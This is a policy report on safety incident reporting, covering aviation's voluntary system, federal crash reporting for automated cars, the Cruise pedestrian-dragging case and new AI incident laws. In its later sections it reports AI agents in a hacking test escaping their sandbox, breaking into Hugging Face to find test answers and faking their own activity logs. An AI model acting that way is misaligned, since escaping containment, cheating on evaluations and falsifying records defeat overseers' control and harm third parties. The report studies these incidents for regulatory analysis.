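On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. Both airlines operated with government approval, but that had not ensured that other airlines learned of the near miss.

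The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run it. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976 and is now open to drone pilots too. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA stamps the strip of the form that bears the person's name and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. Its analysts then remove other identifying details. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement.

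If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still investigate and record a finding. But it will not fine the person or suspend a certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

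The receipt gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude may not know whether a controller noticed, and risks a penalty if the FAA finds out. Filing a report removes that penalty if the conditions are met, and it does not make the FAA more likely to find out, because the agency never sees who sent it. A drone pilot who must file an accident report has the opposite incentive, because that report goes to the agency that looks for violations, which makes detection more likely.

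The immunity was broader at first, and by the late 1970s the FAA thought it was interfering with enforcement. When the agency's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed removing it, people in aviation objected so strongly that he modified the plan. The four conditions limit how much the immunity weakens enforcement, since a reckless pilot or a repeat offender can't use the system to escape punishment.

Accidents are reported through a separate channel. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, and its conclusions about the probable cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. If someone reports an accident or a crime to the ASRS, NASA forwards the report with the name attached. A legal duty to report can work for crashes because they are hard to hide, but voluntary reports are needed for errors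 such as a misheard instruction, which only two people in a cockpit may know about. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, looked at reporting systems in several high-risk sectors and recommended a similar split, with compulsory reports for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary reports for lesser ones.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, about one for every 280 reports. ASRS reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans airline crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

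These results show that people trust the system enough to use it and that rule-makers have drawn on their reports. They do not show how many crashes the system has prevented, which NASA accepts cannot be known. The reports also cannot provide an accident or error rate, for the same reasons as with drones, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports it receives.

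### What approval supplies

| Part of a useful record | Does approval supply it? |
|---|---|
| List of products and operators | Usually, though registration can do this too |
| Baseline rate of harm | Usually for new medicines, often not for devices |
| Threat of losing permission | Yes |
| Exposure | No, unless the regulator also requires usage data |
| Duty to report incidents | No, though a regulator can make it a condition |
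| Staff to read the reports | No |
| Trust among those who report | No |

Approval requirements do not by themselves produce data on exposure, such as hours flown in aviation. US airlines must report their flight hours, so their accident rates have a firm denominator. Private pilots and their aircraft also need certificates, but they have no duty to report hours, so the FAA estimates those hours mainly from a survey, much as it does for drones.

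The law can also require companies to report incidents without requiring approval. Dietary supplements and most cosmetics can be sold in the United States without FDA approval, but companies must report serious adverse events to the agency within 15 business days. Congress imposed that duty on supplements in 2006 and on cosmetics in 2022. Reports about cosmetics now enter the same database as those about prescription drugs, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The drone exemptions and New York's BitLicense combined approval with reporting duties, but regulators could have imposed the duties separately.

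The threat of losing a permit is harder to replace, and it probably helps the ASRS. A promise not to suspend a certificate gives airline pilots, who need one to work, a strong reason to report, but it gives no reason to a hobbyist who has none. That may be one reason drone pilots were slow to use the system. The threat is also weaker when the public needs the product. Infusion pumps and glucose monitors were among the devices with large numbers of late reports, and withdrawing them would have harmed patients. London could threaten Uber more credibly because passengers had other ways to travel.

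Three industries in one country are a small sample, and their harms differ from those in the permissionless cases. A patient injured by a drug usually has a medical record, but when a passenger is harassed in a car, there may be no record outside the company's app. Governments also did not choose at random which industries would need approval. Gailmard and colleagues note that early compulsory reporting systems for health products followed public health crises, so danger may have led governments both to require approval and to collect data.

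That bias should make the approved industries' records look better than approval alone would have made them. Medicines still have a median underreporting rate of 94 per cent, so approval is not enough to produce a complete record. It is less certain whether a regulator can get equally good records without it. A company that will need the FDA's consent for its next product has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, which may improve its reporting in ways none of these studies measured. Comparing prescription drugs with supplements could help answer this, if researchers checked both sets of reports against hospital records.

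## Can a regulator get crash reports without approving the car?

Cars are a good test of whether a regulator can collect incident data on a product it has not approved, because US carmakers certify for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may check later. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives.

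On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a few Cybercabs, taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. Tesla had certified to NHTSA that the cars met every applicable standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of that certification the same day, partly to find out how much it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply. A company whose car can't meet the standards needs an exemption, which is a form of prior approval. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that Zoox, another robotaxi company, had received the first such exemption for an American-built automated vehicle.

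### The standing order

NHTSA gets crash reports through an order it issued in June 2021. An existing law lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", so it did not need a new one. The agency served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the order named 106.

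NHTSA already collected some crash data, but its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why those data were not enough. Manufacturers reported deaths only when someone had alleged a defect, they reported quarterly, and they did not say whether the car had an automated system.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require a person to watch the road. Companies must report a crash if either system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software was switched off just before impact. The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, even an unverified news story.

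NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several requirements from 16 June 2025.

| Event | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day | 5 days; the pedestrian or cyclist must have been struck |
| Airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no longer a trigger for driver assistance |
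| Any other crash, automated driving only | Monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| No crashes that month | Report saying so | Nothing |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | Usually one reports |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

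NHTSA defends the longer deadline convincingly. It says the old one made companies keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. The change to tow-aways, which Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised, is harder to defend because a car can be too badly damaged to drive even if its airbags did not deploy. Ending the monthly "no crashes" reports also made the record harder to interpret, because a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

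The current order runs until April 2028, but federal data collections also need approval from the White House budget office. Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. The order's three-year approval dated from March 2023. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the office to reinstate the approval for three years and said it was planning a regulation to make the order permanent, but it had not yet proposed one.

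In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a more ambitious voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would have shared more safety data and gained a route to exemptions, much like Grossman's exchange of data for freedom to operate. The law firm Sidley reports that NHTSA later withdrew the proposal.

### What the reports led to

NHTSA expects about 9,600 filings a year, including updates, of which some 4,000 concern driver assistance and 5,500 automated driving. It uses them mainly to decide what to investigate. In October 2024, four reports of crashes in poor visibility led it to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system despite its name. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that glare or dust was impairing its cameras or warned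 the driver only just before impact. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day, the company began developing an update to the software that detects impaired cameras. This suggests that having to file the report, or finding out about the crash in order to file it, prompted the work. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

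Some investigations have ended in recalls. In May 2024 NHTSA began examining 22 incidents in which Waymo's driverless taxis had hit objects such as gates and chains or appeared to break traffic laws. A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles, though it had already installed a fix. A longer investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, in which NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, led to a recall of more than two million cars in December 2023. Reports filed under the order contributed to both cases, but NHTSA also used other evidence.

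Customer complaints can reveal incidents that crash reports miss, because a car that runs a red light and hits nothing does not trigger a report. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Teslas running red lights, it had 18 complaints, one media report and six reports under the order. Its later letter to Tesla about this and other traffic violations cites 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports under the order.

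Researchers have used the data too. In 2024 Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation, from federal and Californian records, with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They estimated that the odds of a crash in similar conditions were generally lower for the automated vehicles, but about five times higher at dawn or dusk and twice as high during turns. Because the study included only vehicles that had crashed, it is better at showing which conditions are over-represented among crashes than how often cars crash.

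### What the reports leave out

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure. In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage. It refused, saying that the order was an "early-warning mechanism" for defects, not a programme for comparing technologies, and that the agency could ask for mileage in an investigation. That may be enough to find a defect, but not to tell whether one company's cars crash more often than another's.

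Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi's cameras and sensors record nearly every contact, and its operator receives the data quickly. Many privately owned cars with driver assistance transmit little or nothing, so the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. A company with good data links can therefore report more crashes than a rival that has the same crash rate but detects fewer of them. In R = E × h × d × p, both E and d differ between companies, and NHTSA's public data contain neither.

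Even a company with good data links can miss crashes. In October 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), asking it to explain more than 100 crash reports that might have been late, some filed several months or more after the crash. One of these reports also appears in the low-visibility investigation. The agency asked about system outages and faulty communication modules in the cars, and asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and had been covered in a newspaper. In the low-visibility case, Tesla said limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thought this could have led to underreporting.

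Duplicates and redactions make the public files harder to use. Several companies may still report one crash if they have different information, and the code that links their reports can fail when a vehicle number is missing or wrong. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Researchers often need these details to work out the cause. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) said Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted them. Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked why the agency allowed it.

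The senators also wanted reports of dangerous events that are not crashes. NHTSA had declined in May to require reports of near misses because doing so would add to companies' burden. Two months later, its head said companies must quickly fix a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it need not appear in the agency's crash data.

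School buses are a similar case. Cameras on buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars illegally passing them when children might have been crossing, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that the incidents had continued and that NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had worked in nearly 2,900 robotaxis. NHTSA had this information largely because the school district had its own cameras. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that by July the federal government was also developing rules for how driverless cars behave on the road.

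### Crashes per million miles

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, with the report numbers of its crashes, so outsiders can match the miles to NHTSA's files. The comparison with human drivers is then:

reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes ÷ robotaxi miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that the company's cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80 per cent fewer than the 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes reported to the police, the rates were 2.1 and 4.7, a reduction of 55 per cent.

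The human figures are less certain than the robotaxi figures, because people often do not report crashes. NHTSA researchers estimate that police never hear of about 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Waymo's researchers raised their human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 1.9, and Waymo's would still be about two-thirds lower.

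How a crash is defined matters even more. A study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, partly funded by Cruise, used vehicle sensors and included minor contacts. It found about 65 crashes per million miles, nearly 14 times the police-reported rate in Waymo's comparison. Measuring a robotaxi company's complete log against police data would therefore make robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are.

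A company can also choose definitions that make its safety record look better. According to the senators' letter, which drew on a Reuters investigation, Tesla compared crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed with national figures for a broader group, crashes in which a vehicle was towed. It also counted a crash as involving Full Self-Driving only if the system had been on in the five seconds before the crash, instead of the order's 30. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, had earlier found that the apparent safety advantage of Tesla's Autopilot largely disappeared after he adjusted for road type and driver age.

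Insurance claims provide a separate check on Waymo's numbers because they start with people who say they suffered a loss. In a 2024 study, the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo took part in the study and some claims were still open, but reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

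Results for the worst crashes are less precise. Waymo's researchers reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury over the 56.7 million miles driven by January 2025, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 99 per cent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that companies need far more miles before they can draw any conclusions about deaths.

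Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet with no deaths needs:

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The required distance rises with each death, whoever caused it, to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025, including one in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. If 2,900 robotaxis each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 578 million miles in less than four years, so it is becoming possible to answer the question. The national death rate is still a rough benchmark, because it includes motorways and rural roads, where Waymo has done little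 driving.

These rates are much more reliable than any that anyone can calculate for drones or for assaults in ride-hailing cars. The crash reports are compulsory and public, but the mileage is available only because Waymo chooses to release it.

### The Cruise crash

California, unlike the federal government, requires permits for self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Companies must report collisions to the DMV within ten days, and those testing must also report their mileage each year. To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing.

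Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), held the permits it needed to run a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

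Cruise's staff met officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. The staff at the meetings played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and so did an update about ten days after the crash.

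The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked Cruise for the full video.

| Date | Authority | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2023 | DMV | Received the full video |
| 16 October | NHTSA | Opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved near pedestrians |
| 24 October | DMV | Suspended the permits for driverless testing and deployment |
| 24 October | Utilities commission | Suspended the permit for driverless passenger service |
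| November | NHTSA | Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars |
| June 2024 | Utilities commission | Fined Cruise $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and report more data |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 |

The reporting duty did not make Cruise tell the truth, and the one-day deadline does not explain the omission, since staff already knew what had happened. But the duty made the omission an offence, which gave NHTSA and prosecutors grounds to act. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report its fleet size, mileage and traffic violations, which the standing order does not require. The fines were tiny for a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion.

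The permits let California stop the cars 22 days after the crash. NHTSA had no licence to suspend. It could seek a recall, but if Cruise had resisted, the agency would normally have had to finish an investigation first. The DMV cited both the safety of the cars and Cruise's misrepresentation of the facts, so Cruise lost the right to operate partly because it had given an incomplete account. Two months earlier, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise did so.

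Revocable permits may also have given Cruise a reason to hide the dragging, because disclosing it put them at risk. But Quinn Emanuel found no evidence of a deliberate plan to deceive regulators, and instead blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards them. The DMV could use its power only after another agency had passed on what it knew. Without that conversation, the permits might have stayed in force much longer.

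The DMV's order also applied only in California. Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars elsewhere two days later. It still had not resumed driverless taxi service when GM stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

Texas, where Waymo and Tesla both operate, passed a law in 2025 that lets the state authorise driverless operators and suspend them. Federal policy may be moving away from such state powers. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA described replacing "an onerous patchwork of State laws and regulations" as a key principle. If the laws replaced included operating permits, NHTSA could act as quickly as California did only if it had its own power to suspend a fleet.

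## What must AI developers report today, and what is known from it?

A company can release a chatbot or other general-purpose AI model in the United States without a licence, and until 2026 no American law specifically required it to report the model's failures. California's SB 53 introduced that duty on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Nearly everything the public knows about AI incidents still comes from journalists, victims, lawsuits and the companies themselves.

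### Four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only the largest AI projects use that much computing power. These companies must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

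- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

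A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Earlier drafts of the law covered more incidents. A California Legislature analysis lists late amendments that limited some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it only damages property, but a company does not have to report such a theft to the state.

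| | California | New York | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 in the original Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Suppliers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
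| What they report | The four types above | The same four types | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Serious incidents, which the code of practice defines in similar terms |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
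| Recipient | Cal OES, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Set by member states | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California requires frontier developers of every size to report, but its penalty applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

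The source for New York's 72-hour deadline and first-violation fine is a November 2026 summary by The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's law, SB 315, defines an incident the same way the other two states do. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is also the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

The European definition of an incident covers far more everyday harm. A faulty hiring system that breaks discrimination law could qualify, as could a medical system that contributes to one patient's death. The reporting duty for high-risk systems is the broadest of these duties, but it may be the last to start. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

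For the most powerful general-purpose models, a voluntary EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still report without undue delay, but they can dispute what counts as undue delay.

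China acted before any of them. Its 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government, according to Wei and Heim (2025) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. This requirement serves censorship at least as much as safety.

### Could Washington override the states?

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws but has not done so. A 2025 budget bill originally included a ten-year moratorium on them, as Gailmard and colleagues recount, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The following month, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity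 incident notices* reported that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, if the reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose this route would not necessarily have to send California anything, so a strict federal system could leave the state with no reports while SB 53 remained in force.

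### An attack that did not count

The first serious test of California's definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages.

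The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to look for them. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

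Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the state definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited, which ruled out the first three types of incident and left only deception of the developer. For that type, Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet would be a materially higher catastrophic risk, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk a little.

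Arnold and Llerena's reading, which leaves the question open, is better than the simpler explanation in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That article says the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking inside a sandbox.

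State officials treated the matter as closed. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation done with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

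Faked logs are much better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had in July. They don't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, so Snow may still have been right, but he answered before the most relevant facts were public. Arnold and Llerena had already identified this weakness in the law: a regulator may need an incident's details to decide whether the company must report it.

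OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They could not have insisted on a broader investigation, because SB 53 gives outside investigators no right of access.

To get the facts by other means, California Attorney General Rob Bonta then opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI, and sued the company. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported on 16 November that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security practices. A lawsuit may eventually produce far more evidence than a short incident report, as the passengers' cases against Uber did, but only about events the state already knows about.

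### Incidents found by looking

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. By 30 July it had found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Meta later also disclosed incidents, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these cases either.

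As of July, according to KQED, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted that models had escaped containment. By November, a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), referred to "dozens of recent incidents" of models escaping test environments and exploiting weaknesses on outside platforms. The release accompanied proposals for stricter rules, including broader incident reporting, but did not list the incidents.

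The increase is not a reliable measure of how fast the danger grew, because every term in R = E × h × d × p may have risen. Companies were probably running more tests with more capable agents, which raises E and perhaps h. Anthropic found its three cases by searching old records, which raises d, and OpenAI's admission may have made it easier for others to speak, which raises p. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they ran or how many old logs remain unsearched. Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed no such cases by July, but as KQED pointed out, that does not mean nothing had happened.

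### What California has received

The number of incident reports California has received is not public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports, but it lists no reports and gives no total. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

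Even if every incident were reported, the reports might contain little detail. The law requires the reporting system to collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not require a count of users or tests, or a list of the safeguards that failed. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

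Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. These summaries could warn the state about a dangerous model before an incident. In August, for example, OpenAI said that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some work on it until security improved (Fortune, 2026). The summaries are confidential, and the public learned about Astra because OpenAI announced it.

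The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, federal agencies or other state agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The Legislature said it exempted the reports because they could contain information that threatens public safety. That is a sensible reason to withhold details of an unfixed software flaw, but a poor reason to withhold the number of reports, since an attacker would learn nothing from it.

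From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not expressly require Cal OES to publish the report. Even if the public can read it, CalMatters (2025) noted, readers will not learn which models were involved. Anonymity will be difficult because so few companies train models of this size. People in the industry may recognise the developer if an incident is described in useful detail, so Cal OES may be tempted to leave the detail out.

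The agency also has to decide which reports need attention first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, listed this among the choices California still faced in November. The paper defended SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, which makes the missing count more awkward. The law had been in force for ten months, and lawmakers were already proposing its successor without any published results from it.

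### What reaches the newspapers

Volunteers began recording AI incidents years before legislators did. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020 and collects cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news story. Editors check whether it fits the definition and group stories about the same event under one number, which avoids the duplicates that inflated CERT/CC's counts. Wei and Heim describe two similar crowdsourced collections, AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database.

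The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run an AI Incidents Monitor since 2023. The monitor crawls the web for news reports and classifies the events they describe. This finds more cases with less labour than relying on submissions, but an automated system can misclassify an article about a possible danger as a report of an actual incident, or count two versions of a story as two events.

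Both approaches record a harm only if someone notices it, realises that AI played a part, and tells a journalist, who then publishes the story where the collectors will find it. If one case in ten got past each of the first three steps, a database could record at most one case in a thousand. The real shares are unknown and surely vary. A deepfake of a politician is made to be seen, so it will probably reach the press, but someone wrongly rejected for a job by an algorithm may never learn that a computer made the decision.

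A collector that searches mostly English-language news will also miss incidents in much of the world. Near misses are especially scarce. A newspaper could not have connected OpenAI to the hijacking of the German website until somebody traced it to the company's agents, which took about four months.

The growth of these databases is therefore weak evidence about safety. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million to 300 million. It would be meaningless to divide incidents by users, which would show a fall of nearly half, because many of the incidents involved driverless cars, face recognition or other companies' models. Journalists had also become much more interested in AI.

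The databases are better for learning what can go wrong. A designer can look up past cases of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, or a legislator can check whether a harm is hypothetical. Wei and Heim found that even this use is limited because the entries often lack the technical information needed to prevent a repeat. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society, and developers have not committed to filling the gaps. CalMatters reported in December 2025 that a Stanford group had examined 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents.

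### What the developers can see

Users type their questions into AI developers' own systems, so developers have a record that newspapers could not compile. In October 2025 OpenAI, which then had about 800 million weekly users, published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
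| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

It is unusual for a company to publish figures like these, and they include a denominator, which almost every other record of AI harm lacks. But they count people who showed a sign of trouble, some of whom ChatGPT may have helped, so they can't show how many people got worse because of it. About 5 per cent of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are at risk.

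They are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledged. Let q be the true share of users with the sign, s the share of those users the system catches, and f the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. The measured share m is then:

m = s × q + f × (1 − q)

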